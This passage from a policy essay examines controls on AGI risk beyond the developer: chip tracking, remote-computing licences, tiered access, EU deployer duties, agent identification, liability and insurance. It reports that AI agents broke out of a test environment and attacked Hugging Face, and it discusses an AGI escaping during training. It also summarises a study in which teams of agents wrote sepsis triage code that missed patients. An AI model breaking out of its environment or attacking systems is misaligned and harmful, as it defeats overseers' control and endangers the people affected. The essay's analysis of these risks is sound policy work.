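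The disadvantage is that a court normally acts after something has gone wrong. The state sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models several times. The court will also have to decide which safeguards were adequate in July 2026 without an agreed standard, so a judge who has never seen an AI company's test environment may write the first detailed rules for one.

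California will probably find it easier to prove that someone broke into Hugging Face than that OpenAI should have expected the break-in. The next company will find it much harder to argue that it had no reason to expect one, because several developers have now disclosed similar breakouts.

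## Controls on chips, cloud services, users and infrastructure

California can sue OpenAI because OpenAI is based there. It has much less power over a foreign developer that ignores its courts, or a criminal who has downloaded a model's weights. The frameworks' advice to look beyond the developer is useful in these cases, because regulators can restrict the chips that developers need and reduce the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

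The table lists the seven elements of a duty for each of six controls of this kind. For the two research ideas, the details show one way a legislature could write the duty.

| Control | Status in December 2026 | Duty-holder and trigger | Required act | Evidence and checker | Deadline and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | In a bill close to passing | Companies that the Commerce Department will specify, when a chip goes abroad or changes hands there | Secure the chip with a way to detect illegal diversion | Inspections, signed statements or location signals; Commerce | Rules due within a year; export-control penalties |
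| Limits on remote computing | US law since 19 November | A supplier of chips to a data centre that gives significant computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries | Get a licence | Licence application and customer records; Commerce | Before supplying the chips; export-control penalties |
| Limits on dangerous abilities | Research idea, with voluntary versions | A company hosting a model, when someone asks for a restricted ability | Verify the person's identity and purpose | Usage logs; an independent evaluator | Before granting access; loss of the right to offer the ability |
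| Duties on businesses that use AI | EU law, though the Commission proposed a later start | A business using AI for a purpose the law lists as high-risk | Assign trained people to oversee it, and monitor it | Logs kept for at least six months; national authorities | Throughout use; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Identification of agents | Research idea, with voluntary versions | A business running an agent, when the agent opens an account or spends money | Attach an identifier that leads back to the business | A signed record; the website, then a regulator | Before the transaction; the website refuses it |
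| Repairs to government computers | Binding on US federal agencies | A civilian agency, when officials list a dangerous software flaw | Fix the software or disconnect it | The agency's report; the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Set by each directive; no fine |

### Where the chips go

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling them. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that the underlying issue is who has to know where the chips end up. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

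Congress has put three export-control bills into the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and Congress had not given it final approval as of 9 December. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. These chips are in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of those Washington still allows into China case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not, among other things, help unauthorised people use the chips remotely (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

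The Chip Security Act deals with chip smuggling. Huizenga (2026) offered a version in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, and negotiators may have changed some details since. It would have Commerce require that any AI data-centre chip sent abroad "be secured by a chip security mechanism". That wording doesn't identify who could be fined for a violation. The amendment leaves Commerce to clarify whom the duty covers, though it exempts companies that only manufacture chips for others.

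Commerce could accept several mechanisms, including inspections, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and "pings", in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a 4-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 600 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since the network may just be busy. The test also assumes that the secret key identifying the chip is still inside it, because a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap device in Singapore to answer.

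The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, Nvidia's representatives told him privately, without putting anything in writing, that they could do the tracking.

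*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that an earlier version of the Act made inspections optional and only "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could have the right number of chips in place that morning. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the problem is easy to fix by requiring surprise visits. Another weakness, in the June version, is that Commerce "may" require companies to report a failed location check but doesn't have to, even though these reports would be the most useful feedback in the scheme.

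Even a perfect location check would do little to reduce AGI risk directly. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, so officials might learn that 10,000 chips had gone to China but be unable to stop those chips from training a model. It also exempts chips inside the United States, where most of the leading developers work, so officials would learn nothing about a dangerous training run in Texas.

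### Who rents the computing

A company in Shanghai can get round US restrictions on chip exports by renting chips in a Malaysian data centre. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries this way (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

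In practice this gives data centres a reason to find out who owns their customers. Cloud providers are also better placed than chip sellers to enforce controls, because they can cut a customer off at once. But the location of a customer's headquarters is a crude guide to risk, and the rule does not stop an American criminal from renting chips in Ohio. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs, but it was also aimed at foreigners.

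### Who may use dangerous abilities

A model that finds flaws in software can help both a hospital's security team and a gang trying to extort the hospital. One response is to restrict who can use such a model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models, under checks that tighten as the models become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful models, and every use would be logged and traceable.

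A system would go in the highest tier indicated by any one of its abilities, autonomy, field of use, purpose or safety record. This stops a company from avoiding the checks by calling a dangerous model "educational", but it could also put far too many systems in the top tier. Toh and Jain say that an agent working for long periods with authority to act on outside systems should move towards that tier, and many agents doing routine office work already fit that description. They would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers.

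The early access for "trusted partners" under the June 2026 executive order is a voluntary version of this. Roll Call reported that its aims include strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Giving defenders a head start is a sensible use of tiers, because nobody else permanently loses access.

None of this works once a developer publishes a model's weights. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. The developer may not know that the altered copies exist.

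### Businesses that use AI agents

The EU's AI Act calls a business that uses an AI system a deployer. If the use is on the Act's high-risk list, which includes hiring and credit scoring, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep logs. If it sees a serious risk, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

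This is a much better rule than "AI systems should be overseen" because it specifies a duty-holder, a required act and evidence. Its weakness is the list of uses that trigger it. For example, the list covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity, but an agent that answers a water company's email may fall outside it, even if an engineer has carelessly connected that agent to the same network as the pumps.

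Deployers also run agents in teams, which can behave worse than their members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge cost $500, which put the average at $1,445 or more. The agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between safety and money.

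Programs written by a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A model's record in one task was thus a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave in another.

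Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. One agent managed the project and divided it among eight coders, who were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the average gap from 24 points to about 4. The same explanation fitted the news task less well.

The researchers then tried several remedies. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's code, helped with most models but unevenly. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems.

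*Controlling AGI Risk* predicted that AI would need new controls because it doesn't fear prison or disgrace. But the human practice of appointing a safety lead worked on agents that had no job or reputation to lose, because it settled who would check the whole program and who could repair it. Peer review, another human control, mostly failed. Regulators therefore have to test human controls on AI rather than assume they will work or fail. The law could require deployers to test each team of agents as they will use it, since tests of a single agent would have missed this problem.

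The study covers only Claude models, and all its agents were trying to do what they were asked. A program that treated every patient would also have scored perfectly on safety, so the score reflects caution more than skill. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a different problem. They cooperated well, but on something they should not have been doing, and a safety lead drawn from the same group might have joined in.

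### Identifying agents

It took five days for the public to learn whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. If agents carried identifiers, a victim could find the responsible company sooner. As with number plates, a registry could link each identifier to a business and reveal the name only to a court or a regulator with good reason to ask.

Some websites already recognise digital signatures from agents whose operators choose to provide them. An agent breaking into a computer won't identify itself, so a duty to identify agents would work best where a service can refuse those that don't. For example, a bank could reject a large transfer from any software without a valid identifier. Applying the same rule to news sites would gain very little and would let somebody compile a record of what people's agents read for them.

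### Protecting the targets

The June executive order also aims to make attacks fail by calling for a clearinghouse, run with industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and set priorities for distributing repairs. The clearinghouse could prevent cases where several companies' models find the same flaw but nobody fixes it. However, no company has to take part, and the order does not require a hospital that receives a repair to install it.

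Federal agencies have firmer duties. The order directs CISA to issue binding directives that prioritise defending the government's civilian systems, and to expand programmes that use AI for defence. An earlier directive, from 2021, generally gave agencies two weeks to fix each newly listed flaw that attackers were already exploiting. CISA can't fine an agency that misses the deadline, so the consequences are mostly embarrassment and pressure from the White House.

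These directives do not bind private power companies or hospitals, but some of them are already covered by other rules. For example, large American electricity companies must meet compulsory cybersecurity standards, and regulators can fine them $1 million or more a day. Extending such rules to cover AI-assisted attacks would be quicker than writing new ones, and the regulator would already know the companies.

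### Liability and insurance

Liability can cover the farms, banks and hospitals that use AI agents, even though no legislature can write a detailed rule for each one. If a business must pay for the harm its agent causes, it has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. Insurers can then ask for specific precautions, as they do when they charge less for a warehouse with sprinklers.

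Liability works badly for the largest losses. Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $2 million. It would refuse to pay $10 million a year for a safeguard that removed the risk. If the law required it to carry $10 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be $10 million a year, bringing its total expected cost to $12 million. The safeguard would then be worth buying, provided the insurer cut the premium in return.

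The American nuclear power industry has such a scheme. Each operator carries its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to around $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial reason to care how carefully the others work. A similar pool might suit a handful of AI developers, but it would be far too small for the worst disasters and could not compensate anyone after human extinction. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base prices. In late 2025, several insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some business policies.

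Victims may also struggle to prove who caused the harm. An attacker might use one company's model to find a flaw, another's to write the code, and an altered open model to run the attack. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and makes proof somewhat easier. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence, which gives companies a good reason to keep their logs. It can also presume the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

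### Choosing where to act

If regulators tried to put controls everywhere, they would spend most of their effort on harmless people. Suppose a cloud company checks a million customers, 50 of whom are dangerous. If the check catches 90% of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would flag 45 dangerous customers and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the company checked only the 2,000 customers who rent the most computing, it would wrongly flag about 20. It would miss attackers who need little computing, but it could investigate every alarm properly, and the other 998,000 customers would keep their privacy.

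Surveillance also puts privacy at risk. A log of everyone's requests to an AI model would include medical worries, legal problems and political opinions, which thieves and some governments would want. Logging only the use of a few dangerous abilities is much easier to justify than logging everything in case it becomes useful.

Duties can also overlap. A European hospital that uses AI to sort patients may have to satisfy the AI Act and the laws on data protection, medical devices and cybersecurity. One incident could require four reports to four authorities while the hospital's engineers were still trying to stop it. A single report shared among the authorities would take less work and probably be better.

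Extra safeguards are worth adding only if they fail for different reasons. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will both miss only one in 100 if their failures are independent. If both rely on a log that the attacker has altered, they will miss the same attacks. Rasmussen similarly warned that layered defences tend to degenerate together.

A regulator could start with one harm, as the Knight Institute's essay did, and ask who can stop it. If an AI agent tries to poison a town's water, the chip's seller can't see the attack. The cloud provider can cut off the agent unless the attacker owns the hardware. The developer can train its model to refuse, but that doesn't help once somebody has altered a downloaded copy. The water company can fit a dosing pump that physically cannot add a lethal amount of a chemical. This works against any attacker, human or AI, and an inspector can test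 the pump in an afternoon. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so the regulator would have to start with the largest.

The best place outside the developer to stop a biological weapon may be the companies that make synthetic DNA, because there are few of them and they can refuse a dangerous order whoever designed it. But if an AGI escapes while a company is still training it on its own chips, export rules, customer checks and deployers' duties would be irrelevant. Well-defended infrastructure might limit the damage, but only the developer could have prevented the escape.
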